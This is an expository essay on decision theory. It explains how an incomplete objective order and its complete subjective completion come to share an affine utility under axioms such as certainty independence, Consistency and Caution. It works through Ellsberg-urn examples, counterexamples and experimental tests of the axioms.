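This picture gives a shorter proof for two functions. Under containment, a point further to the right is never lower. A convex set that does not lie on one line contains a disc, and in any disc some point is both further right and lower than another. So all the points lie on a line. The line is not vertical, because options with equal u have equal v. It does not slope downwards either, so unless v is constant, it slopes upwards with slope a.

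If v is constant, the line is horizontal and a is zero. The implication from u(x) ≥ u(y) to v(x) ≥ v(y) then holds for any u. This describes a person who can justify preferring some lotteries to others but is indifferent when choosing. Gilboa and colleagues exclude this case with two axioms. Monotonicity requires f ≽ g whenever f gives a lottery at least as good as g's in every state, so a person indifferent between all lotteries would be indifferent between all acts. Nontriviality rules this out by requiring some act to be strictly better than another. When containment holds, the lemma does not need to assume that u is nonconstant, since a constant u would force v to be constant too. The assumption is needed under the weaker condition of no strict disagreement, because a constant u ranks no lottery strictly above another and so satisfies that condition for every v.

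Now let v be the cube of u. Cubing preserves the order of numbers, so the implication holds in both directions, but v is not au + b, and the plotted points lie on a curve. If u is 0 at the worst prize and 1 at the best, an even gamble between them has u = 0.5 and v = 0.125, although the average of v at the two prizes is 0.5. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare state that any increasing transformation of a utility represents the same preferences, but not every such transformation has expected-utility form. Here v represents the same order as u and lacks that form only because of the numbers chosen.

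A non-affine v can also represent a different order. Suppose u again runs from 0 to 1, and let v be the smaller of u and 0.5. A person with utility v ranks lotteries by u up to 0.5 and is indifferent between all lotteries at or above that level. This order contains the order given by u and is complete, transitive and mixture continuous, but it violates independence. The person is indifferent between lotteries with u = 0.6 and u = 1, but mixing each half and half with the worst prize gives lotteries with u = 0.3 and u = 0.5, and the person prefers the second. So independence is needed for the containing order as well as for the contained one.

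Mixtures are needed because they provide the pairs of options that two different utilities rank differently. If the only options are the three sure prizes, any two utilities that rise from worst to best satisfy the implication, even if one puts the middle prize at 0.2 and the other at 0.3. The plot then consists of three separate points, which need not lie on a line.

The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose one person gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and another gives it 70%. For a single toss, both people rank the four possible events (heads, tails, either and neither) in the same order of likelihood. With two independent tosses, their rankings differ. The first person considers two heads (36%) less likely than tails on the first toss (40%), while the second considers two heads more likely (49% against 30%).

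De Meyer and Mongin apply their theorem to atomless probabilities, for which every event of positive probability has a part with a smaller positive probability. By Lyapunov's 1940 theorem, the joint range of such probabilities is convex, even though events are not mixed as lotteries are. If two people have atomless probabilities, and the second considers one event at least as likely as another whenever the first does, then by the lemma one probability is an affine function of the other. Both assign 0 to the impossible event and 1 to the certain one, so they are equal.

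The last counterexample concerns the existence of u. It compares the person from the previous section, who always minimizes the chance of death and considers the £5 only to break ties, with someone who cares only about the chance of death. If the first person weakly prefers x to y, then x carries no greater chance of death, so the second person also weakly prefers x. The second person's order therefore contains the first person's lexicographic order. Both orders are complete, transitive and independent. The containing order has an affine utility, the chance of survival, but the lexicographic order has none, so the lemma does not apply.

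Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, criticizes finance textbooks for overlooking this possibility, including one in which Fama and Miller assert that completeness and transitivity are enough for a utility function. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Aggregation for general populations without continuity or completeness*, use a theorem that preserves part of the lemma when utilities are vectors. If g and f have a convex joint range and equal values of g always imply equal values of f, then f is a linear function of g plus a constant. In the example, g is the pair (chance of survival, chance of the £5) and f is the chance of survival. The linear function drops the second number, so g cannot be recovered from f.

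There is no similar counterexample with the roles of the two orders reversed. Suppose the contained order has a nonconstant affine utility, there are finitely many prizes, and the containing order is known only to satisfy independence and transitivity. The containing order is complete, because it contains a complete order, and it inherits every indifference. It is therefore continuous, by Bauch's theorem that independence and enough indifferent lotteries imply continuity. So on lotteries, continuity needs to be assumed only for the contained order, although proofs about acts usually assume it for both.

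### Two utilities first, then one

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) applies the lemma to someone who has several models of the world and worries that none of them is right. This person has one incomplete order and one complete order, and each compares acts by a more complicated rule than unanimity or maxmin. But on constant acts both orders are complete, continuous and independent, so they have affine utilities u and v by Herstein and Milnor's theorem. The proof then uses containment to obtain the one-way implication between u and v, and the lemma completes the argument.

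The argument needs both the axioms and containment. The Archimedean axiom and independence give each order an affine utility, and containment makes the two utilities the same, provided that the containing order is not indifferent between all lotteries. The lexicographic order is contained in another order but has no affine utility. The two utilities in the earlier table, which put the middle prize at 0.4 and 0.6, differ because neither order contains the other.

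## Certainty independence and what it adds

Two orders share a utility if they rank constant acts by the same affine function, but people also have to choose between acts whose results depend on an unknown state. Full independence requires that mixing any third act into two such acts, in the same proportion, never changes their ranking. Many people violate this requirement, and so does the maxmin rule. Certainty independence is weaker because it applies only when the third act is constant. If x is a constant act and the weight α lies strictly between 0 and 1, the person must rank αf + (1−α)x against αg + (1−α)x exactly as they rank f against g.

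### Hedging in Ellsberg's urns

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; final version published 1989) introduced certainty independence. It begins with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B contains 100 balls, each black or red, in unknown proportions. A person wins $100 by correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people do not care which colour they bet on, but they prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B.

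No probability for urn B explains this preference. Someone indifferent between betting on black and betting on red in urn B should consider each colour 50% likely, which makes these bets as good as those on urn A.

The preference also violates full independence. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the person bets on black or on red in urn B. The two bets hedge each other, since each wins when the other loses. Whichever ball is drawn, the person wins with a chance of one half, as with urn A, so they prefer the coin toss to either bet on urn B alone. But they are indifferent between the two bets, and under independence they must stay indifferent when each is mixed half and half with the bet on red. Mixing in the bet on red turns the bet on black into the coin toss and leaves the bet on red unchanged, so independence requires the coin toss to be exactly as good as the bet on red.

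Hedging can even reverse a strict preference, as Ghirardato and colleagues illustrate with another of Ellsberg's urns. It contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are each blue or yellow. A cautious person may prefer betting on red to betting on blue. If each bet is mixed half and half with a bet on yellow, the blue-yellow mixture wins with a chance of exactly one third, since 60 balls are blue or yellow. The red-yellow mixture wins with a chance of one sixth if there are no yellow balls, and one half if there are 60. Under the maxmin rule, the bet on red is worth 1/3 and the bet on blue 0, but the red-yellow mixture is worth 1/6 and the blue-yellow mixture 1/3, so the ranking reverses.

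Gilboa and Schmeidler restrict independence to mixtures with constant acts partly because a constant act yields the same lottery in every state and so can't hedge anything. They also argue that a person can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than a mixture with an arbitrary one, and is therefore less likely to reverse their preference after mixing.

In the two-state example from the first section, state 1 has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. The maxmin rule values f = (1, 0) and g = (0, 1) at 0.3 each. Their even mixture has utility 0.5 in both states, so the rule values it at 0.5, which violates full independence. Mixing f evenly with a sure 0.5 instead gives (0.75, 0.25), whose lowest expected utility is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.4. By symmetry, the same mixture of g is also worth 0.4, so the two mixtures are equally good, as certainty independence requires.

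This works for every constant act, because mixing one in shrinks all of an act's expected utilities by the same factor and adds the same number to each. The probability that gave the lowest expected utility therefore still gives the lowest.

Some acts that are not constant also provide no hedge. Ghirardato and colleagues call an act crisp if mixing it into two equally good acts always leaves them equally good. They prove that an act is crisp exactly when it has the same expected utility under every probability the person takes seriously. In the urn with three colours, the bet on red is crisp, because its chance of winning is one third however many balls are yellow. An act can therefore provide a hedge only if its expected utility depends on the unknown probabilities, and constant acts are the simplest acts whose expected utility does not.

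### From the axioms to a utility and a functional

Given a utility u, each act f produces a profile φ, which lists the utility of f's lottery in each state. A functional I assigns a number to each profile. In the maxmin rule, for example, that number is the profile's lowest expected utility.

Suppose that an order over acts, each of which yields finitely many different lotteries, satisfies completeness, transitivity, certainty independence, the Archimedean axiom, monotonicity and nontriviality. Then there are a nonconstant affine utility u and a functional I such that f ≽ g exactly when I gives f's profile at least as high a number as g's. The functional never falls when utility rises in some state, and it satisfies

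I(aφ + b) = aI(φ) + b

for every a ≥ 0 and every number b, where adding b means adding it in every state. The functional is unique, and u is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Ghirardato and colleagues state the result in this form and note that it follows from the first steps of Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof.

The first step is to find u. A mixture of constant acts is itself constant, so certainty independence is the same as full independence among constant acts. The calibration proof therefore gives an affine utility u on them. As before, monotonicity and nontriviality ensure that u is not constant. For convenience, we choose the zero point so that some lotteries have positive utility and others negative.

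The second step finds a certainty equivalent for each act f, meaning a constant act that is as good as f. By monotonicity, getting the best of f's lotteries in every state is at least as good as f, and getting the worst in every state is at most as good. As in the calibration proof, completeness and the Archimedean axiom then imply that some gamble between these two lotteries is as good as f. The value I(φ) is the utility of this gamble. The step fails without completeness, because under the unanimity rule in the example above, every constant act with utility strictly between 0.3 and 0.7 is unranked against (1, 0).

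The value of an act must depend only on its profile φ. If two acts yield different lotteries but the same utilities in every state, monotonicity makes them equally good, so they have the same value. Without monotonicity, this can fail. The two utilities from the first section assign 0.4 and 0.6 to the middle prize, and both assign 0.5 to an even gamble between the worst and best prizes. Suppose two states are equally likely, and a person uses the first utility in state 1 and the second in state 2. The average of the two utilities represents the person's preferences over constant acts, and it gives 0.5 to both the middle prize and the gamble. But an act that yields the middle prize in state 1 and the gamble in state 2 is worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45. This act has the same profile, (0.5, 0.5), as the constant gamble, which is worth 0.5, even though the person's preferences satisfy full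 independence and every axiom on the list except monotonicity.

The last step derives the equation for I. Let y be the certainty equivalent of f, so u(y) = I(φ), and let z be a constant act with utility c. Since f ∼ y, certainty independence gives αf + (1−α)z ∼ αy + (1−α)z. In terms of utilities, this says

I(αφ + (1−α)c) = αI(φ) + (1−α)c.

Setting c to 0 gives I(αφ) = αI(φ), so halving an act's utility in every state halves its value. Adding a constant b then works as follows:

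I(φ + b) = 2I(½φ + ½b) = 2(½I(φ) + ½b) = I(φ) + b.

If one of these profiles contains utilities that no lottery has, Gilboa and Schmeidler scale it down until the axiom applies, then scale the result back up.

With two states, the equation implies that I(1, 0) and I(0, 1) determine the whole functional. Any profile with φ₁ ≥ φ₂ equals φ₂ plus (φ₁ − φ₂) times (1, 0), so its value is φ₂ + (φ₁ − φ₂)I(1, 0). Profiles with φ₂ > φ₁ depend on I(0, 1) in the same way. If I(1, 0) and I(0, 1) are both 0.3, the person follows the maxmin rule with probabilities for state 1 from 0.3 to 0.7. If I(1, 0) is 0.3 and I(0, 1) is 0.7, the person maximizes expected utility with a probability of 0.3 for state 1. If both are 0.7, the person ranks acts by their highest expected utility over the same range of probabilities.

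Certainty independence thus says nothing about whether people should avoid uncertainty. To obtain the maxmin rule, Gilboa and Schmeidler add an axiom called uncertainty aversion, which requires that if f ∼ g, any mixture of f and g be at least as good as g. For two profiles φ and ψ of equal value, this axiom immediately gives

I(½φ + ½ψ) ≥ ½I(φ) + ½I(ψ).

If φ has the higher value, one can add the difference to ψ in every state, apply the inequality, and then subtract it. This uses the equation for constants, so it depends on certainty independence. A functional that satisfies both the inequality and the equation is a minimum of weighted averages. The weights are probabilities, because monotonicity makes them nonnegative and they add up to 1, since a sure 1 has the value 1. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that the closed, convex set of these probabilities is unique.

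Ghirardato and colleagues point out that if mixing two equally good acts never changes their value, the same lemma leads to expected utility with a single probability. They also analyse the case with no axiom about hedging, where an act's value lies between its lowest and highest expected utility over the set of probabilities that represents the person's unambiguous preferences. How close the value is to the lowest can differ between acts.

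### Why the unit of utility matters

Only the first step of the proof produced the affine utility, and it used certainty independence only among constant acts. The rest of the axiom ensures that the functional works with any choice of unit and zero. For an example in which these two contributions separate, let a person with two possible states rank acts by

V(φ) = min(0.5φ₁ + 0.5φ₂, 0.2φ₁ + 0.8φ₂ + 0.1).

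A constant act with utility c has the value min(c, c + 0.1) = c, so the person ranks constant acts by u, which is affine. The order is complete, transitive, monotone and continuous, but it violates certainty independence. The act (1, 0) has the value min(0.5, 0.3) = 0.3, so the person prefers a sure 0.35. Mixing each half and half with a sure 0 turns the sure amount into 0.175 and the act into (0.5, 0), which has the value min(0.25, 0.2) = 0.2, so the person now prefers the act.

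The number 0.1 causes the reversal, because it is an amount of utility and doesn't shrink when φ does. Suppose a second person applies the same V to the utility ½u. Both people rank all lotteries identically, because their utilities differ only in unit, but the first prefers the sure 0.35 to (1, 0) and the second has the opposite preference. Describing the first person's preferences with ½u also requires changing 0.1 to 0.05. Changing the zero point doesn't cause this problem, because adding a constant to both utilities adds the same constant to V.

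Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2005), in *Certainty independence and the separation of utility and beliefs*, prove that certainty independence is necessary for separating utility from the rest of the representation in this way. They relate this to the common assumption in economics that tastes are stable while beliefs change with new information. They call the axiom mild but "not completely innocuous", which seems fair. If two people follow the maxmin rule and share a utility, they can differ only in their sets of probabilities. For two people who use V, sharing a utility up to a change of unit isn't enough, because the number 0.1 is meaningful only once the unit is fixed.

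V belongs to the family of variational preferences. *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2006) characterizes preferences that rank acts by the minimum, over all probabilities p, of the expected utility under p plus a penalty c(p). The penalty is never negative, and it is 0 for some p. The higher the penalty, the less weight the person gives to p as a possible worst case. In the example, the penalty is 0 when state 1 has probability 0.5 and rises linearly to 0.1 as that probability falls to 0.2. It is infinite for all other probabilities. Between 0.2 and 0.5, expected utility plus the penalty is linear in the probability of state 1, so it always reaches its minimum at one of the two ends, and the probabilities in between never matter.

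If the cost is 0 within a set of probabilities and infinite outside it, the person follows the maxmin rule. Multiplier preferences, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent use in macroeconomics, are another special case, in which the cost of a probability grows with its distance from a reference model.

Variational preferences satisfy weak certainty independence. Under this axiom, if αf + (1−α)x ≽ αg + (1−α)x for a constant act x, the same ranking holds when any other constant act y replaces x and the weight α stays the same. Replacing the constant act shifts both utility profiles by the same amount. The axiom does not require the ranking to hold after a change in α, which would also rescale the profiles.

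Even weak certainty independence is enough for an affine utility on constant acts. Suppose that x ∼ y but ½x + ½z ≻ ½y + ½z. By the axiom, replacing z with x in both mixtures gives x ≻ ½x + ½y, and replacing z with y gives ½x + ½y ≻ y. So x ≻ y, which contradicts x ∼ y. The same argument rules out the opposite ranking, so mixing z evenly into two equally good lotteries leaves them equally good. This is Herstein and Milnor's very weak version of independence, which together with mixture continuity gives an affine utility.

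An order can also preserve rankings under rescaling but not under the addition of a constant. For utilities of at least 0, let a third person rank acts by

W(φ) = min(0.5φ₁ + 0.5φ₂, 1.5 × (0.2φ₁ + 0.8φ₂)).

W again gives every constant act its own utility. Each row of the table compares (1, 0) with a sure 0.35 before and after mixing.

| | Unmixed | Mixed evenly with a sure 0 | Mixed evenly with a sure 1 |
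|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 0.35, under all three rules | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.675 |
| (1, 0) under maxmin | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| (1, 0) under V | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| (1, 0) under W | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The maxmin person prefers the sure amount in all three columns. The person who uses V prefers the act after either mixture. Weak certainty independence requires the ranking to be the same in both cases, because the two mixtures have the same weight. For the person who uses W, mixing with 0 preserves the ranking but mixing with 1 reverses it. All three people have the same u, so they disagree only because they treat uncertainty differently.

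The axioms on mixing with constants can be weaker still. In *Ambiguity in the Small and in the Large*, Ghirardato and Siniscalchi (2012) directly assume that the person has an affine utility on constant acts, along with monotonicity and a condition that limits how fast the value of an act can change near any given profile. They can still recover the set of probabilities behind the person's unambiguous comparisons without assuming certainty independence or uncertainty aversion. Certainty independence is therefore more than enough to settle whether two orders share a utility. Its additional content concerns how the person compares acts that depend on the state, which experiments can test.

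### Testing the axiom with urns

Baillon and Placido (2019), in *Testing constant absolute and relative ambiguity aversion*, tested separately whether people's rankings stay the same after adding a constant and after rescaling. They recruited 78 participants at Erasmus University Rotterdam and excluded eight who had repeatedly chosen a plainly worse option. Participants chose repeatedly between each bet, which paid €30 or nothing, and a lottery with a known chance of €30. Their choices revealed the chance at which they considered the two about equally good. This matching chance plays the same role as I(φ), with the utility of €30 set to 1 and that of nothing to 0.

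One urn contained five red balls, five black balls and ten that were yellow or green in unknown proportions, with at least one of each. Suppose someone's matching chance for a bet on yellow is 0.2. If the bet also wins on red, the chance of winning rises by 0.25 however many balls are yellow. Both full and weak certainty independence then predict a matching chance of 0.45, or 0.7 if the bet wins on black as well.

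On average, adding red raised the matching chance by 0.28 for bets on yellow and for bets on green. Adding red and black raised it by 0.52 for yellow and 0.54 for green, compared with a prediction of 0.5. Participants therefore became slightly less averse to the unknown proportions as their chances of winning improved. Three of the four differences were significant at the 1% level, and the fourth only at the 10% level.

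To test rescaling, the experimenters compared urns of different sizes. A bet on yellow has half the chance of winning if ten red and black balls are added to the ten unknown ones, so certainty independence predicts that the matching chance also halves. The average matching chance was 0.03 below that prediction. In a comparison between urns with 30 and 60 balls, it was 0.01 below the predicted half.

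Variational preferences do not explain these data better than maxmin does. Because costs are never negative, halving all the utilities while keeping the costs the same cannot reduce the value to less than half its original level. In the example with V, the value falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The average participant deviated from the maxmin rule in the opposite direction. Variational preferences may still be a useful generalization for other purposes.

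The average deviations are small, and they may instead have arisen because the participants did not follow expected utility even when they knew the chances. On average they were risk-seeking when the chance of the better prize was one in four and risk-averse when it was three in four, which suggests that they gave too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Baillon and Placido calculated that even an extreme, rarely observed form of this distortion would shift the tests of adding a constant by no more than 5%. The distortion could affect comparisons between the urn with ten balls and the one with 20 more strongly, so Baillon and Placido left these out when classifying individuals, and they counted a deviation only if it exceeded 5%.

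| Of 70 participants | Aversion falls as chances improve | Constant | Aversion rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant | 31 | 29 | 10 |
| Rescaling | 34 | 26 | 10 |

Only 18 of the 70 participants were constant in both respects, as certainty independence requires. Of the 29 who showed a clear dislike of ambiguity, four were constant in both respects and so fit the maxmin rule on both tests. The exact share means little, because the group is so small and the experimenters chose the margin.

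Payment is another concern in experiments of this kind. Experimenters usually pay for one choice selected at random, so that people take every question seriously. As Baillon, Halevy and Li explain in *Randomize at your own Risk*, someone who bets on an event in one question and against it in another then has a one-half chance of winning whether or not the event occurs, so the random payment itself provides a hedge. Baillon and Placido tried to reduce the problem by having a participant draw the question that would count, in a sealed envelope, before anyone made a choice. They acknowledge that this may not eliminate hedging. Any participants who did hedge across questions would have appeared less averse to ambiguity than they were.

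König-Kersting, Kops and Trautmann (2023) report a later experiment in *A Test of (Weak) Certainty Independence* and conclude that people's responses to ambiguity contradict both versions of the axiom. They trace the failure of several prominent models to these axioms and recommend models in which a person's attitude to ambiguity can depend on the chances of winning. Baillon and Placido had made a similar recommendation. The smooth ambiguity model allows this dependence. It takes an act's expected utility under each probability, applies a curved function to it, and averages the results. The model satisfies weak certainty independence if the curve is exponential and preserves rankings under rescaling if the curve is a power function, but with other curves it may do neither. In every case it keeps an affine utility on constant acts.

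Other experiments challenge that affine utility itself. In *Ambiguity Aversion With Three Outcomes Comment*, Chen and Schonger study a thought experiment by Mark Machina with two acts that several leading theories, including the maxmin rule and variational preferences, rank as equally good. In three experiments, participants instead preferred the act whose ambiguity affected the low outcomes. Chen and Schonger show that independence is enough to predict indifference here. Participants were also more often indifferent if they answered consistently on Maurice Allais's test of independence, which involves only known chances. Part of what looks like an attitude to ambiguity may therefore come from violations of expected utility for ordinary lotteries.

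In a 2024 working paper, Jain and Nielsen tested independence using lotteries with known probabilities from across the whole range. Economists usually expect people to violate independence by overvaluing certainty. Jain and Nielsen found violations in the opposite direction much more often, including when they replaced the sure option with a slightly uncertain one. These violations are a bigger problem for a shared utility function than the choices people make in Ellsberg's urn experiments, because someone who merely hedges can still have an affine utility on constant acts, but someone who violates independence among lotteries cannot.

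## How an incomplete order and its completion are shown to share a utility

Gilboa and colleagues require a person's incomplete order to satisfy full independence, but require only certainty independence for the complete one. They call the incomplete order objective because the person can justify its comparisons to others, and they call the complete order subjective.

They defend the different treatment by comparing an objective preference to a statement that someone can prove. Someone who can prove that f is at least as good as g can extend the proof with the usual argument for independence, which shows that mixing h into both acts preserves the ranking. A subjective preference need not rest on proof. Someone may call the bets (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally good only because nothing favours either, and need not be embarrassed to prefer an even mixture, which hedges the two bets.

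Each order is a preorder that satisfies monotonicity, mixture continuity and nontriviality. The objective order also ranks all constant acts, and the subjective order ranks all acts.

### The unanimity rule

In Theorem 1, Gilboa and colleagues show that the objective order satisfies its axioms exactly when it follows the unanimity rule with a nonconstant affine utility u and a closed, convex set of probabilities. The set is unique, and u is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Truman Bewley had earlier proved a similar theorem for strict preferences. The 2010 version starts from weak preferences and allows infinitely many states.

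The proof begins with the constant acts, where the order is complete, so the calibration argument gives u. As before, monotonicity ensures that only the utility profiles of acts matter. By independence, the ranking of profiles φ and ψ depends only on the difference φ − ψ. To see why, suppose φ′ − ψ′ = φ − ψ. Mixing ψ′ evenly into φ and ψ gives ½φ + ½ψ′ and ½ψ + ½ψ′. The first equals ½φ′ + ½ψ, so mixing ψ evenly into φ′ and ψ′ gives the same two profiles. Independence therefore ranks φ against ψ as it ranks φ′ against ψ′.

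Let K be the set of differences that make the first act at least as good as the second. Adding two members of K, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another member, so K is a convex cone. If K is also closed, there is a collection of weighted sums such that a difference belongs to K exactly when every sum is at least zero. Monotonicity implies that K contains every profile without negative entries, so no weight can be negative. Scaling the weights in each sum to add up to 1 makes them probabilities.

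Mixture continuity is needed to show that K is closed. The axiom concerns only mixtures of two acts, but a closed set must contain the limit of every convergent sequence of its members, so the proof also uses monotonicity. Suppose a sequence in K converges to φ. Mixing a little of a large constant into φ raises it above some member of the sequence in every state, so by monotonicity the mixture is in K. As the share of the constant shrinks to zero, mixture continuity implies that φ is in K.

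Suppose there are two states and the probability of the first lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The difference between the bet (1, 0) and a sure 0.4 is (0.6, −0.4). Its expected value is 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.4 = −0.1 if the probability is 0.3, and 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.3 if it is 0.7. Neither this difference nor its negative belongs to K, so the bet and the sure 0.4 are unranked.

### One utility and one set of probabilities

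The axioms on the subjective order give it an affine utility v on constant acts and a functional that assigns values to uncertain acts, but they don't relate v or the functional to u and the objective set of probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues connect them with two further axioms.

Consistency, which is the same condition as containment, requires that if f is objectively at least as good as g, it is also subjectively at least as good. If the person could prove that f is at least as good as g, others could use the proof to show that a subjective preference for g was wrong.

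Caution requires that if an act f is not objectively at least as good as a constant act x, then x is subjectively at least as good as f. So the person chooses the constant act unless there is proof that the uncertain act is at least as good.

According to Theorem 3, a pair of orders satisfies all these axioms exactly when the objective order follows the unanimity rule and the subjective order follows the maxmin rule, with both rules using the same utility u and the same set of probabilities. The theorem does not assume uncertainty aversion, which Gilboa and Schmeidler needed to derive the maxmin rule from a single order.

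The first half of the proof concerns constant acts, on which both orders are complete, independent and mixture continuous. They therefore have affine utilities u and v, neither constant. Consistency means that u(x) ≥ u(y) implies v(x) ≥ v(y), so by the lemma on containment, v = au + b with a positive. Changing the unit and zero of v makes the two functions equal.

For the second half, let k be the lowest expected utility of an act f over the objective set. Every probability in the set gives f at least k, so f is objectively at least as good as a sure k, and by Consistency it is subjectively at least as good too. For any sure amount above k, some probability in the set gives f less than that amount, so f is not objectively at least as good as it. By Caution, the sure amount is subjectively at least as good as f. So f is subjectively worth at least k and no more than any amount above k, and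 is therefore worth exactly k. The subjective order thus follows the maxmin rule with the objective set. Since only one closed, convex set can represent a maxmin order, the two sets are equal.

In the example, the incomplete order does not rank the bet (1, 0) against a sure 0.4, so Caution makes the sure 0.4 at least as good as the bet in the completion. The same holds for a sure 0.31 or 0.301. Consistency makes the bet at least as good as a sure 0.3. So the bet is worth 0.3, and the person strictly prefers the sure 0.4.

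### Removing one axiom at a time

The table shows what can happen in this example if one or both of the linking axioms, or one of the axioms on the subjective order, is missing.

| Axiom removed | Is the utility still shared? | Worth of the bet (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0.3 |
| Caution | Yes | Any number from 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Consistency | Yes | Any number from 0 to 0.3 |
| Consistency and Caution | Not necessarily | Any number from 0 to 1 |
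| Certainty independence | Yes | 0.3 |
| Mixture continuity | Yes | Possibly no exact number |

Without Caution, a person could maximize expected utility with p = 0.6. They would then value the bet at 0.6 and prefer it to the sure 0.4, and their subjective order would still contain the objective one. Gilboa and colleagues note that if the subjective order follows the maxmin rule with its own set of priors, Consistency holds exactly when the utilities agree and that set lies inside the objective set.

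The orders still share a utility without Consistency, though this is less obvious. If one constant act is not objectively at least as good as another, then the second is strictly better, because the objective order ranks all constant acts. For constant acts, Caution therefore implies that the subjective order never strictly reverses a strict objective preference, and this is enough to prove the lemma. But without Consistency, the pair loses the lower limit on the value of uncertain acts. For example, the maxmin rule with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 satisfies Caution, but it values the bet at 0.1. The person would then choose a sure 0.2 over a bet whose expected utility is at least 0.3 under every probability that the evidence allows.

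Certainty independence includes independence among constant acts. Without that part, Consistency alone allows the subjective order to rank lotteries more coarsely than the objective one. The earlier example of a person who is indifferent between all lotteries with utility 0.5 or more extends to acts. Suppose there is no evidence about the two states, so the probability of the first can be anything from 0 to 1. An act's lowest expected utility is then its utility in the worse state. The subjective order ranks acts by this number but treats every number above 0.5 as 0.5. This order is complete, transitive, monotone and mixture continuous, and the pair satisfies both Consistency and Caution. But the person is subjectively indifferent between a sure utility of 0.6 and a sure utility of 1, although the second is objectively better.

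Independence among constant acts makes such a tie spread to all lotteries. Let the best prize have utility 1 and the worst 0. A lottery with utility 1 and one with utility 0.6 are as good as the best and worst prizes with 60% of the best prize mixed into each:

1 = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 and 0.6 = 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1.

So if the two lotteries are tied, independence ties the best prize with the worst. The same works for a tie between any utilities r > s. Take α = r − s and mix in a lottery with utility t = s/(1 − r + s), which lies between 0 and 1. Then

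α × 1 + (1 − α)t = r and α × 0 + (1 − α)t = s.

Consistency makes lotteries with equal utility equally good subjectively, so it does not matter which lotteries have these utilities. If the best and worst prizes are tied, Consistency implies that everything between them is tied too, including every act, which contradicts nontriviality. If there is no best or worst prize, the same argument applies between any two lotteries, one above the tied pair and one below it.

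A higher utility therefore means a strict subjective preference, and u represents the subjective order on constant acts. This derivation uses no continuity axiom for the subjective order, whose mixture continuity on lotteries follows from that of the objective order.

The subjective order needs its Archimedean axiom only to ensure that every uncertain act is exactly as good as some lottery. Suppose the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility as p ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and breaks ties by expected utility at p = 0.5. Mixing in a constant act rescales both numbers by the same factor and shifts them by the same amount, so certainty independence holds. The order is also complete, transitive and monotone, satisfies Consistency and Caution, and ranks constant acts by u. But the bet (1, 0) is better than a sure 0.3 and worse than any larger sure amount, so no lottery is exactly as good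 as the bet.

When probabilities range from 0.3 to 0.7, monotonicity and Consistency exclude coarser rankings even without assuming independence for the subjective order. Suppose again that all lotteries with utility 0.5 or more are tied, and that those below 0.5 are worse. By monotonicity, the acts (1, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.4) are then tied. The first has an expected utility of at least 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, so by Consistency it is at least as good as a sure 0.58. The second has an expected utility of at most 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.47, so a sure 0.47 is at least as good. By transitivity, the sure 0.47 is at least as good as the sure 0.58, which contradicts the assumption that lotteries below 0.5 are worse.

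The same reasoning extends a tied range past either of its ends until it covers all lotteries. It works whenever some event has a probability strictly between 0 and 1 under every member of the objective set. Independence among constant acts then follows from the other axioms. For the general case, Cerreia-Vioglio (2016) proves in *Objective rationality and uncertainty averse preferences* that Theorem 3 still holds if independence among constant acts replaces certainty independence. He concludes that Caution is the main reason the subjective order follows the maxmin rule.

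### Strict caution in place of independence

Theorem 4 drops certainty independence, monotonicity and nontriviality from the assumptions about the subjective order, requiring only that it be a complete and mixture-continuous preorder. Gilboa and colleagues instead strengthen Caution to Default to Certainty, which says that if f is not objectively at least as good as a constant act x, then x must be strictly better than f subjectively.

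With Default to Certainty, the proof no longer needs the lemma. If u(x) ≥ u(y), Consistency makes x subjectively at least as good as y. If u(x) > u(y), then y is not objectively at least as good as x, so Default to Certainty makes x subjectively strictly better. The two orders therefore coincide on constant acts, and u represents both. The ranking that treats all lotteries above 0.5 as equal satisfies Caution but violates the stronger axiom, because it does not prefer a sure 1 to a sure 0.6.

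The subjective order also inherits monotonicity from the objective order. If f is subjectively at least as good as g in every state, it is objectively at least as good in every state, since the orders agree on lotteries. Because the objective order is monotone, the act f is then objectively at least as good as the act g. By Consistency, f is also subjectively at least as good as g.

By monotonicity and mixture continuity, some constant act r is subjectively exactly as good as f. The act f must be objectively at least as good as r, because otherwise Default to Certainty would make r subjectively strictly better. So u(r) is at most k, the lowest expected utility of f. If u(r) were less than k, f would be objectively at least as good as a constant act with utility k, which is strictly better than r. By Consistency, f would then be subjectively strictly better than r, contradicting the choice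 of r. Therefore u(r) = k, and the subjective order follows the maxmin rule. Certainty independence is then a consequence of the theorem.

Default to Certainty is stronger than Caution only without the theorem's other assumptions. Faro and Lefort (2019) point out in *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* that the two axioms are equivalent for any pair of orders that follow the unanimity and maxmin rules with the same utility and probabilities. If some probability gives f an expected utility below u(x), then f's lowest expected utility is also below u(x), so the maxmin rule ranks x strictly above f.

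### Starting from the complete order

Ghirardato and colleagues instead assume only a complete order that satisfies certainty independence, the Archimedean axiom, monotonicity and nontriviality. They derive from it the incomplete order of unambiguous preference, which keeps only the rankings that hold under every mixture with a third act.

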